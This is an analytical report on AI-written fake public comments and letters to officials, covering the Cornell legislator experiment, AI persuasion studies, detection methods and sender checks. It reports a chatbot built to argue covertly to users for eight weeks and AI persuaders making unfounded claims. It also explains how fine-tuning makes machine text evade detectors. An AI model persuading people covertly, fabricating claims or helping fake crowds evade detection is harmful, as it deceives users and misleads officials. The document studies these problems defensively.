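In 2017, submitting millions of comments was cheap, but writing a different text for each one was expensive. At $3.33 each, 8.5 million different 200-word comments would have cost more than $28 million, nearly seven times what Broadband for America spent on the whole campaign. At current prices, the same comments would cost about $23,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol and about $1,150 with GPT-6 Luna. A small campaign, however, could always afford to make each message different. The 85 emails sent to the Bay Area board would have taken human writers about 14 hours and cost $283.

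Varied wording helps a campaign only if somebody would otherwise notice the repetition and hold it against the campaign. The emails about the Transco pipeline in 2025 were nearly identical, although a model could have written 1,500 different ones for about $4. The organisers may have seen no need, since form letters are a normal part of advocacy. Varying the emails would not have helped them once two commissioners wrote back to the named senders.

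One county is limited evidence, and the known cases probably include too many crude campaigns, because careful ones are harder to find. The doubters still seem to be right that language models add little when officials only count their mail, since copied text already works on them. But when analysts search a docket for duplicates, a model can easily vary the wording and remove the clue they relied on to decide where to look.

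In either case, the organiser has to pay for names and delivery. If the price of GPT-6.2 Sol rose tenfold, the text of the 20,000 letters would cost $486 more. A sender check that cost the organiser one dollar per message would add $20,000.

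## What fabricated messages do to the people who receive them

An organiser who buys 20,000 cheap letters hopes officials will mistake them for real ones. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether officials do. They emailed fabricated letters to 7,132 American state legislators and counted the replies.

### The Cornell experiment

Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Students associated with the Cornell Political Union, a debating society, drafted left-wing and right-wing letters on each one. Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* that the researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, on 12 of these letters, one for each side of each issue. With so few letters, "trained" may only mean that they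 showed them to the model as examples. GPT-3 wrote 100 new letters for each position, or 1,200 in all.

A program sent 32,398 emails, four or five to each legislator, alternating between student letters and machine letters. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner explain that they measured replies because they assumed a busy legislator would not answer a letter that was clearly robotic or nonsensical. A lower reply rate would therefore mean that the letters were less credible.

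Legislators answered 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the machine letters. The emails were split about evenly between the two kinds, and there were enough of them that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.8 points, so the 1.9-point difference is probably real, but small. The two reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, the machine letters had a slightly higher reply rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The whole gap came from policing, reproductive rights and taxes, where the reply rate for machine letters was about four points lower.

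### What a reply shows

Both kinds of letter in this experiment were fake. Cornell students wrote the "human" ones, and few of them can have lived in the districts they wrote to. The results therefore compare GPT-3 with students at posing as constituents. A real constituent might have mentioned a local school or a closed road and received more replies than either GPT-3 or the students.

Legislators' comments suggest as much. When Kreps and Kriner told them about the experiment afterward, several wrote back to explain why they had ignored some of the emails. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, by a former congressman from New York, reports that some disregard anyone who doesn't identify themselves as a local constituent. Others know their districts well enough to be suspicious of an unfamiliar name. One legislator from a less affluent district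 said that his constituents "write like they talk", whereas the machine letters were formal. A student's letter could easily have failed all of these tests too.

The wording of the letters evidently gave little indication of whether a person or a model had written them. Kreps and Kriner print the openings of two letters against gun control and attribute one to a student and the other to GPT-3. The New Republic prints the same two openings with the attributions reversed.

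A reply is also weak evidence that the legislator believed the letter. In one letter written by GPT-3, the sender introduced herself as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter". Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes an answer to her that begins "I am confused" and asks whether her name is really Rebecca. That answer presumably still counted as a reply.

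Some offices reply without judging the letter. PoliticsHome describes a study in which 63% of British MPs sent a holding reply to an emailed policy question, but only 46% gave a substantive answer. An office that acknowledges every letter, or none, treats convincing and unconvincing letters alike, which narrows the gap in reply rates. The legislators who did read the letters critically may therefore have been better at telling them apart than the 1.9-point gap suggests.

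GPT-3 is also far behind today's models, which would be unlikely to make a mistake like calling Rebecca a father. But legislators have much more reason now than in 2020 to suspect that a machine wrote a message, so a repeat of the experiment could come out either way. Nobody seems to have published one with a current model and real legislators.

The legislators in the experiment never agreed to take part. Daniel Linville, a member of the West Virginia House of Delegates, complained that the researchers had not answered his questions about why they had faked constituents. Erickson (2023), in *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*, takes his side and points out that many state legislators have other jobs and few staff. Erickson also wrongly says that a machine wrote all the letters. The experiment drew roughly 5,300 replies, which at five minutes each would have taken about 440 hours that could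 have gone to real constituents.

The defence for not telling legislators about the test is that they would have read their mail differently, which would have ruined it. Political scientists had used the same method before, sending emails under invented names to find out whether legislators discriminate by race or ethnicity. That is a fair argument for running such an experiment once, but a weaker one for repeating it every time a better model appears.

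### Whether fabricated letters change votes

Nobody can say whether the 20,000 emails changed the South Coast air quality board's seven-to-five vote. The board voted once, after the emails had arrived, so there is no vote without them to compare. The Cornell results don't answer the question either, because a legislator can reply politely to a letter and then vote against the request in it.

The best evidence would be records from before the emails arrived. The rules would have won a majority if two of the seven opponents had voted for them. If notes or messages showed that two of them had planned to vote yes, and had mentioned the volume of mail when they changed their minds, that would be strong evidence that the emails decided the outcome. If all seven had been opposed from the start, the emails made no difference. The members' own accounts now would be less reliable, since few politicians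 would want to admit that fake mail had swayed them.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* reports a field experiment on whether information about constituents' opinions changes legislators' votes. ModernAction, a website that helps people write to Congress, summarises what appears to be the same study. By its account, legislators who saw their district's actual opinion shifted their votes to match it, while the other legislators' votes bore no relation to district opinion. If that is right, legislators might also respond to false information that they believed. But they may well trust figures on district opinion more than a large number of emails, and testing the effect of false information would mean deceiving legislators about a live vote.

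Influence is easier to trace in regulations than in votes, because a comment can propose wording that later appears in the final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 US federal agencies over ten years, and used language models to extract claims from the comments and match them to provisions in the rules. Agencies had adopted some of the comment's wording in 10.8% of cases where a comment matched a provision they had changed, and in 26% of cases where it matched a provision they had added. These percentages are approximate, because a manual check of 70 of these judgments confirmed only 80%.

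Shared wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, because the agency's staff may already have been planning it. The method also wouldn't show whether the South Coast emails had any influence, because they asked the board to reject the rules and so proposed no wording.

Spangher and colleagues also had language models write their own feedback on proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of it matched points that real commenters had made. The models' feedback was more general, with less evidence and no personal experience behind it. An agency can't copy a vague objection into a rule, so comments like these would probably have little direct effect on the rule's text. They would still be useful to an organiser who only wants to quote a large number of comments.

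### When officials stop trusting their mail

Fabricated letters can do harm even if nobody believes them, because an official who can't tell which letters are fake may discount all of them, including the genuine ones. Suppose a legislator receives 100 genuine letters in favour of a bill and 100 against it, and an organiser adds 200 fabricated letters in favour. The count is now 300 to 100. If the legislator suspects that half of the mail is fake and halves both numbers, the count becomes 150 to 50, which is still three to one. Discounting all the mail equally leaves the distortion in place and makes the 200 genuine letters count for less.

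Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to pay less attention to the volume of mail and more to district polls and town meetings. But polls cost money and can attract fabricated respondents too, and town meetings mostly attract the people angriest about an issue. The former congressman in The New Republic says his briefing before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. His staff could spot organised mail fairly easily then, but he believes it has become virtually impossible to tell fake letters from heartfelt ones. The Cornell experiment doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion, but a legislator who shares his belief will discount the tally anyway.

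Kevin McCabe, an elected representative, has already decided not to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine engagement. He complains that a constituent with a cheap subscription can generate a 2,500-word rebuttal in thirty seconds, while a legislator who takes it seriously may spend hours checking each point. He promises to keep answering people who disagree with him, but asks constituents for their own thoughts in their own words.

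The time problem arises even when nobody fakes an identity, since McCabe is describing exchanges with actual constituents. His way of recognising machine writing is more worrying. One sign he lists is a style that doesn't match the named author's education or background. A legislator who applies that test could easily dismiss a letter that a poorly educated constituent had worked hard on.

Help from a chatbot could weaken an honest letter even if the legislator doesn't object to the help. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) hypothesizes that civil servants will find AI-edited messages more polite and respectful, but also less urgent and less in need of an empathetic reply. Making an angry letter courteous may remove some of what an official would have learned from it.

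People distrusted easily sent messages before chatbots existed. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told a congressional subcommittee that email and online petitions make it easier to contact Congress but can seem less authentic to the staff who read them. In Neblo's survey of 1,001 American adults, more than 40% of those who had not contacted their representatives thought that members of Congress didn't care about their concerns. If people also come to believe that officials assume their letters are fake, more of them may stop writing, which would leave organised groups sending a larger share of the mail. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, plan to test this by telling some people how language models can write political messages, then asking whether contacting a representative still seems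 worthwhile.

The evidence that officials discount their mail because of AI consists mostly of predictions and individual complaints. No survey seems to have measured how much less weight they give it.

### Software that reads the mail

Officials also deal with the volume by using software to read the messages. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies lets people leave remarks on draft laws, and some drafts receive tens of thousands. Wilson (2025) told the same subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that a program called Ulysses 6 groups these remarks by argument and estimates whether their tone is positive or negative. Legislators can then see the main arguments for and against a bill without reading every remark.

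Some legislators would like more help managing the messages they receive. Westminster Brief's *Technology* records Chi Onwurah's complaint in the House of Commons that her inbox was full of lobbyists' spam and "Russian and Chinese bots". Microsoft's AI assistant kept offering to write her emails, which she didn't want, but did not help her manage the ones she received.

Sorting comments by argument makes a large docket readable and helps preserve a single unusual comment that might otherwise be lost among the form letters. But finding 10,000 letters with the same argument doesn't establish that 10,000 people sent them. If a summary shows that most commenters oppose a rule, that figure includes the fabricated letters, and the official who reads it no longer sees the odd details that might have raised suspicion. In the South Coast case, a chart would have counted the misdirected thank-you email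 as ordinary opposition.

Removing duplicates is only a partial remedy. Spangher and colleagues grouped nearly identical comments before analysing them, so that a mass campaign would not dominate the results. This method might count a form letter signed by 10,000 real people only once, but count 10,000 fabricated letters separately if their wording varied enough.

Software can also make mistakes that nobody catches. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of a defence bill. An error in a summary of constituents' mail would be harder to notice, because few people outside the office see those summaries. Advocacy groups have also begun using AI agents to contact Congress, according to Keeping Pace, a newsletter on technology in legislatures. Some letters may soon pass from one program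 to another without anyone reading them.

### Persuading voters

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether AI can change voters' minds, and their results appear to conflict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders the researchers could recruit. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that argued covertly for two months barely changed people's political views.

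Hackenburg and colleagues had British participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and then rate it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares each group of human persuaders with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
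|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their own conversations, but it still won. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

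The AI's advantage came from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

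Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on people who were free to ignore it. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

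The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. But a more sensitive index of three questions showed a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to discuss basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did argue, it wrote a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More frequent mentions didn't seem to help. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those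 with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it.

Timing probably explains part of the gap between 1 and 21 points. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many covert messages were weeks old by the final survey. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

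The two experiments are therefore compatible. AI is very persuasive when someone spends a quarter of an hour discussing an issue with it, but few voters do. The campaign chatbot in Wisconsin texted a million people and had about 10,000 conversations. If each conversation had the full effect of 21 points, which is a generous assumption for a contested election, the campaign would have gained about 2,100 supporters. That is 0.2% of the people it texted, though enough to decide a close race. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) had already argued that generative AI influenced the 2024 elections far less than many people predicted.

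### Why a fake crowd works differently

Neither experiment is very informative about fabricated letters, because these give officials false information about what other people think and don't have to persuade anyone that their arguments are right. A board member who still believes that heat pumps would save lives may vote against them after concluding that 20,000 residents are furious, and may do so without having read the letters.

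Targeting officials also reduces the number of people a campaign has to reach. To move public opinion by one point in a region of 17 million people, a persuader has to change 170,000 minds. The organiser of a fake crowd only has to mislead a board of twelve, and on a close vote perhaps only one or two of its members. Low reach limited Velez and colleagues' chatbot, but it is no obstacle here because officials are obliged to accept mail from strangers.

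By contrast, a voter persuaded by a chatbot really holds the new opinion, even if the chatbot's claims were untrue. If that voter then writes to a legislator, the letter is genuine, and the voter will confirm its views to anyone who phones to check.

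## Telling machine-written political text from human text

An official who suspects that a machine wrote some of the mail can run it through a detector, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. People are poor at judging this themselves and tire quickly, so a legislative aide with 20,000 letters to read would become less accurate within the first morning. In *Can Humans Tell?*, participants improved over their first 15 to 20 news items, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they increasingly answered "fake".

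Most detectors either measure how predictable the words are or learn from labelled examples. Another approach is to have the model leave a hidden mark, called a watermark, in its text. The methods differ in how much help they need from the model's developer, which matters because the organiser of a fabricated campaign can choose a model whose developer cannot help.

### Word probability

A language model tends to pick words to which it gives a high probability, so its writing is usually more predictable than a person's. Perplexity measures this. If a text has N words, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gives to each word in turn, then

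Perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A text has a perplexity of 40 if a language model assigns every word a probability of 1 in 40. Alsadhan found a median perplexity of 65 for Donald Trump's real tweets and medians of 32, 38 and 52 for imitations by three commercial models.

Using the measure as a detector requires choosing a cut-off. A cut-off of 45 would catch the typical imitation from two of those models but miss the typical one from the third, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It would also flag any of Trump's own tweets that happened to be predictable.

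A more elaborate method, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a text and measures how they affect the probability a language model assigns to it. The model's own text tends to be near a local peak in probability, so most changes make it less probable, whereas changes to human text can raise or lower its probability.

Detectors that use a language model's probabilities work best when that same model wrote the text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model if they know which model it was and have the same version, but only the developer can supply them for a closed model. Detectors therefore often use probabilities from other models instead. Binoculars, for example, compares those from two open-weight models, so it needs nothing from the developer of the suspected model.

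Lerner and Yvon showed that nationalist manifestos are less predictable to language models than social democratic ones. A detector that relied on perplexity might therefore be more likely to flag a social democrat's genuine letter as machine-written than a nationalist's. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to tell human from machine-written text using labelled examples of both. Its builders usually fine-tune a small language model such as RoBERTa. They don't need the suspected model's probabilities, but they do need plenty of its output. Anyone can pay for output from a commercial model, but outsiders can't get it from a model that an organiser has fine-tuned and kept private.

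Classifiers do very well on text like their training examples and much worse on other text. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) scores detectors by the chance that they rate a random machine-written post as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best classifier scored 0.97 on posts from the researchers' own collection, but no detector scored above 0.72 on an outside collection of bot posts. Classifiers also do worse on text from newly released models, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), so they need regular retraining to stay accurate.

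### Watermarks

A watermark slightly changes a model's choice of words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a program can detect. Suppose a secret rule selects half of the vocabulary at each step, and the software makes those words a little more likely. About half of the words in ordinary text would be favoured. If 140 of the 200 words in a letter are favoured, the letter is probably watermarked, because fewer than one unmarked letter in ten million would have that many by chance. Watermarks work much less well on social media posts, because posts are shorter. If 21 of the 30 words in a post are favoured, the proportion is the same, but about one unmarked post in 47 would have at least that many by chance.

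A reliable watermark would cause far fewer false accusations than the other methods. But it works only when, as *AEyeDE* (2026) puts it, "generation-side cooperation is available". The software that runs the model has to apply the watermark, so a developer can enforce it on its own servers but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that the value of watermarks depends on whether everyone adopts them. Partial adoption could mislead officials. If only the popular commercial chatbots applied watermarks, officials could flag a letter from a constituent who had asked one for help but miss 20,000 letters from an organiser using a downloaded model.

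### What fine-tuning does to detection

Text from prompted models is fairly easy to detect if the classifier has trained on similar text, as Herbold and colleagues found with their imitated panellists. Dawkins and colleagues tested whether this also holds for fine-tuned models. They built test sets in which half the posts were written by humans and half were ones they had generated, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

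The researchers first tested detection under favorable conditions, training a RoBERTa classifier on posts from the same model and the same kind of prompt that it would be tested on. They then tested off-the-shelf detectors, including GPTZero, a commercial product. The table shows the accuracy of both kinds of detector on posts from each model, when prompted and after fine-tuning on 2,000 posts.

| Model | Classifier trained on that model's posts | GPTZero |
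|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 99.0% → 83.8% | 82.2% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 99.2% → 80.3% | 91.2% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% → 74.1% | 97.1% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% → 71.6% | 94.5% → 49.4% |

GPTZero did well on the prompted posts, so it can't have mislabeled many human posts as machine-written. For its accuracy to fall to 50% with the fine-tuned posts, it must have labeled nearly all of them as human. The human participants' accuracy also fell, from 61.2% with the prompted GPT-4o to 53.9% with the fine-tuned version, which was little better than GPTZero's.

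The 71.6% overstates what an agency could achieve, because no agency would have thousands of labelled posts from an organiser's private model. Dawkins and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on posts from a closely related model. A classifier trained on the ordinary GPT-4o scored 50.5% on posts from the fine-tuned version. For the smallest Llama model, fine-tuned on 800 posts, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% when the classifier's examples came from the same model fine-tuned on 2,000 posts instead. Those two Llama versions differ very little, and a real defender would face a much larger difference.

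All of this evidence comes from short English posts on X and from models released in 2024. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on longer texts, and a letter to a legislator is several times as long as a post. But they also maintain that their main findings extend to all kinds of text, and some evidence from literary writing supports this. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the commercial detector Pangram recognised 97% of the literary texts by prompted models, but only 3% of those by fine-tuned models.

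Detectors may fail in a different way when a model imitates a particular person. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that features which usually separate human from machine text can indicate the opposite when a model copies someone's personal style. A detector that relies on them could then do worse than chance, mistaking the imitation for human writing and the person's own writing for machine text. Adapting text to a group seems to affect detection less. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), existing detectors caught 72% of the texts that models had adapted well to a target group and 80% of those they had not adapted.

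Both detectors and language models have improved since 2024. No study from 2026 seems to report how well a current detector recognises letters from a fine-tuned model. Other researchers have found that detectors are even less accurate when people rework machine-written text to evade them.

### AI use in two parliaments

Detection is more promising when the texts are long, formal and alike. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) examined 4,209 British written statements, which ministers use to make announcements to Parliament without giving a speech, and 13,565 Swedish motions, which are proposals from members of parliament. The texts date from 2021 to April 2026.

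To train their classifier, the researchers took 1,400 texts in each language from before 2021, when almost nobody had access to a capable language model. A chatbot summarised each text, and a chatbot then wrote a new text from the summary. This is a sensible imitation of how a busy politician might give a chatbot a few key points and ask for a draft.

The classifier adds up evidence from individual words and pairs of adjacent words:

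s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_V f_V

Here f₁ is the number of times the first word or pair appears in the text, w₁ is its weight, and V is the number of words and pairs on the list. The constant α shifts the total up or down. If s is zero or more, the classifier labels the text as machine-written. Each weight starts from a simple comparison of the training texts:

Starting weight = (machine count − human count) / (machine count + human count)

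A phrase that appears 30 times in the machine texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. Training then adjusts all the weights to reduce mistakes. "UK" becomes evidence of a human author, because the chatbots more often wrote "United Kingdom".

Anyone can check which words led to a decision, which is an advantage when the decision amounts to an accusation. Such checks also show that a single word proves little. One human paragraph about whaling contains "constructive", which counts strongly towards a machine author, but the paragraph's total score was still −11.8, which points to a human author.

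Suvanto and colleagues tested the classifier on paragraphs they had kept out of its training. It was right 95.0% of the time in English and 97.2% in Swedish, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish as machine-written. The researchers then applied it to the newer texts, first to each whole text and then paragraph by paragraph, ignoring paragraphs that were very short or gave an uncertain result. The table shows the share of texts it flagged.

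| British year (Swedish session) | British, whole text | British, any paragraph | Swedish, whole text | Swedish, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – |
| 2022 (2021–22) | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 (2022–23) | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 (2023–24) | 0.3% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 (2024–25) | 0.2% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (2025–26) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

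Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for the names of popular chatbots and related terms, and read every text that contained one. None disclosed that its author had used AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, recommends labelling such documents, but its guidelines are not binding.

The rise is hard to explain without AI, especially in Sweden, where it is steady and large. But some individual figures are less reliable. The British figure of 2.1%, for example, covers only the first four months of 2026. Ministers published an average of about 800 statements a year over the whole period, so that figure probably represents five or six statements.

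The paragraph figures also include false alarms. The classifier flagged 2.4% of British statements in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 3.5% in 2022. Edinburgh Napier University, where two of the researchers work, lists the 3.5% as texts "with some AI content", but nearly all of them must be mistakes because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. If the error rate has stayed at its 2021 level, about 13% of the British statements in 2026 contain a machine-written paragraph, rather than 15.5%. With the same correction, about 30 of the "around 300 motions" in Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* are probably false alarms.

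Both universities reported no significant differences between political parties. This result is informative about Sweden, but in Britain only ministers make written statements, so comparing parties there mostly means comparing one government with the next.

This classifier learned from text written by prompted chatbots, so its results don't show that it could detect text from a fine-tuned model. Two members of the group, Minerva Suvanto and Mattias Wahde, had earlier tested a detector on political speeches from *ParliaBench*, a collection by Koniaris and colleagues that includes output from fine-tuned models. That may be the closest anyone has come to testing whether a detector can identify text from a model that imitates a political party. Suvanto and colleagues mention that keeping punctuation helped slightly, but they don't give the detector's accuracy.

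### Many comments from one account

Short texts are easier to classify if the detector can combine several by the same author. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) had GPT-4 write comments for two Reddit forums from the 2016 US presidential campaign, one for Trump's supporters and one for Hillary Clinton's. In one version, they gave the model a real user's comments from 2015 and had it write that user's next comment in a 2016 discussion.

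The researchers looked through random samples and found it difficult, if not impossible, to tell the real comments from the artificial ones. This is only their impression, since they did not test other readers, but it agrees with the experiments that did. They then computed an embedding of every comment, averaged the embeddings for each user and trained a simple classifier on 80% of the users. It identified the real users among the remaining 20% with an F1 score of 0.99 in both forums.

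Averaging across each user's comments probably helped a great deal. Users had an average of 52 comments each in the Clinton forum and 14 in the Trump forum, so the quirks of any one comment would largely cancel out. Some of GPT-4's habits also appear only across many comments. About 22% of the users in the Trump forum had a history of opposing him, but when GPT-4 wrote for the forum's users, opposition almost vanished.

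The result is encouraging for platforms, which can see everything an account has posted, but less useful to a legislator, because most constituents write only once. The conditions also favoured detection, since GPT-4 was not fine-tuned and the classifier had trained on GPT-4's comments. Dawkins and colleagues' classifier reached 99.9% under similar conditions.

### False alarms among 20,000 comments

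A detector that catches 95% of machine-written comments can still be wrong about most of the comments it flags. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, a language model wrote 5% of them, and the detector wrongly flags 6.2% of the human ones, which was the false positive rate for British paragraphs. The detector would correctly flag 950 machine-written comments and wrongly flag 1,178 human ones.

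Machine-written comments caught: 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 950

Human comments wrongly flagged: 20,000 × 0.95 × 0.062 = 1,178

The detector flags 2,128 comments, and people wrote 55% of them. An agency that threw out every flagged comment would discard more human comments than machine-written ones.

This happens because human comments far outnumber machine-written ones, so even a small error rate on human comments produces more false flags than correct ones, despite a high success rate on machine-written comments. The proportion of flags that are wrong therefore depends heavily on how many comments a machine wrote, which the agency doesn't know.

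| Share written by a machine | Caught | False alarms | Share of flagged comments that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | 1,228 | 13% |
| 5% | 950 | 1,178 | 45% |
| 20% | 3,800 | 992 | 79% |
| 50% | 9,500 | 620 | 94% |

Fine-tuning makes the problem much worse. If a detector is only 71.6% accurate on both human and machine text, it catches 716 of the 1,000 machine-written comments and wrongly flags 5,396 of the other 19,000, so only about 12% of its flags are correct.

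A better detector exists for some texts. Suvanto and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged only about one in 770 whole British statements from 2021. At that rate, the agency would have about 25 false alarms instead of 1,178. But those statements average more than 500 words and all come from ministers writing in much the same style. Nobody has shown that a detector can do as well on short letters from thousands of strangers.

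An agency can also ignore the doubtful cases. When Suvanto and colleagues accepted only paragraphs with a total of at least 10 or at most −10, false alarms on the 2021 statements fell almost to zero, but about 18% of the statements had no paragraph clear enough to classify.

Detectors are more useful for estimating how much of a docket is machine-written than for deciding which comments are. If the agency knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the share of comments flagged:

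Machine-written share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share caught − false positive rate)

In the example, the detector flagged 10.64% of all comments. The estimated machine-written share is (0.1064 − 0.062) / (0.95 − 0.062), or 5%, which is correct even though most of the individual flags were wrong. This method's weakness is that it needs an accurate false positive rate for the type of text being tested. If the rate for these comments were 10%, the same number of flags would imply that less than 1% of the comments, or about 150, were machine-written. An agency could measure the rate by running the detector on comments it received before 2022.

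Shill (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that detectors' false alarms are concentrated in short texts. Shill also points out that people routinely run their writing through grammar correction and formatting tools, but most tests of detectors use human text that hasn't been through them. Dawkins and colleagues warn that false alarms may be more common for some demographic groups and for people with different language skills. A constituent writing in a second language might therefore be more likely both to use a grammar checker and to be wrongly accused of sending a machine-written letter.

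Politicians can also be accused of using machine-written text. In November 2023, a podcaster claimed that a chatbot had written a speech on education by South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa. Another man then ran the speech through several free detectors and posted the results, according to Daily Maverick's *Fact-Check* (2023). Free detectors make it easy to produce a result that looks scientific, and few people who share it will ask about the false positive rate.

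### What a perfect detector would miss

Even with a perfect detector of machine-written text, an official could not tell which letters were fabricated, because that depends on whether the named person exists and agreed to the message.

Many of the letters a detector flagged as machine-written would be honest, because constituents use chatbots too. So do a growing number of politicians or their staff, if the parliamentary figures are right. Dawkins and colleagues stress that these tools can help people write clearly in a language they are not proficient in. A minister whose office drafts a statement with a chatbot is still responsible for its content.

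Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would miss many fabricated letters. Language models like today's did not exist in 2017, so it would have flagged none of the nearly 18 million fake comments in that year's net neutrality docket. It would also have missed the letters that Cornell students wrote to legislators under invented names. An organiser worried about detectors could go back to form letters.

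The idea of a perfect detector assumes that every text was written either by a person or by a machine. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that researchers have no clear definition of machine-generated text, which makes their tests inconsistent. A constituent might write a letter and have a chatbot correct the grammar, dictate three points and have it write the rest, or rewrite half of what it produced. None of these letters is fake, but people could reasonably disagree about which ones a detector should flag.

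Detectors also can't show why a text was written. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) notes that they infer machine authorship from statistical traces, without access to the operator's instructions to the model. A resident who wants help with one angry letter about heat pumps and an organiser who wants 20,000 of them may get very similar drafts from the same model.

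## Checking the senders instead of the text

An official who can't judge a letter by its wording can check whether the named sender exists, whether that person agreed to the letter, and where it came from. These checks work whether a person or a machine wrote the letter.

### Confirming that the sender exists

The weakest check only tests whether a human is submitting the comment. Many websites use a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle or background test that programs are supposed to fail. It stops simple scripts, but a person who passes it can still type in somebody else's name.

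A confirmation email is a stronger check. The agency sends a link to the address on the comment and counts the comment only if someone clicks it. This filters out comments with made-up addresses and lets people object if an organiser has used their address without permission. It doesn't catch comments that use mailboxes the organiser controls, or show where the sender lives.

An agency can also compare names and postal addresses with a register, such as the list of voters. This catches invented people and residents of other districts, but it does not catch stolen identities, because the name and address match. In the 2017 net neutrality docket, a register would have exposed most of the names a student's software invented but let through many of the real names the industry-funded campaign used. A voter list would also wrongly reject people who had just moved or were not allowed to vote.

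### Asking the people named

To find out whether people agreed to the messages, an official can pick some at random and ask them. If a share p of the names is false and n randomly chosen people answer truthfully, then

Chance of finding at least one false name = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of the names are false, each answer has a 90% chance of confirming the comment. The chance that 29 answers all confirm their comments is 0.9^29, or 4.7%, so 29 answers give a 95% chance of finding at least one false name.

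| Share of names that are false | Answers needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
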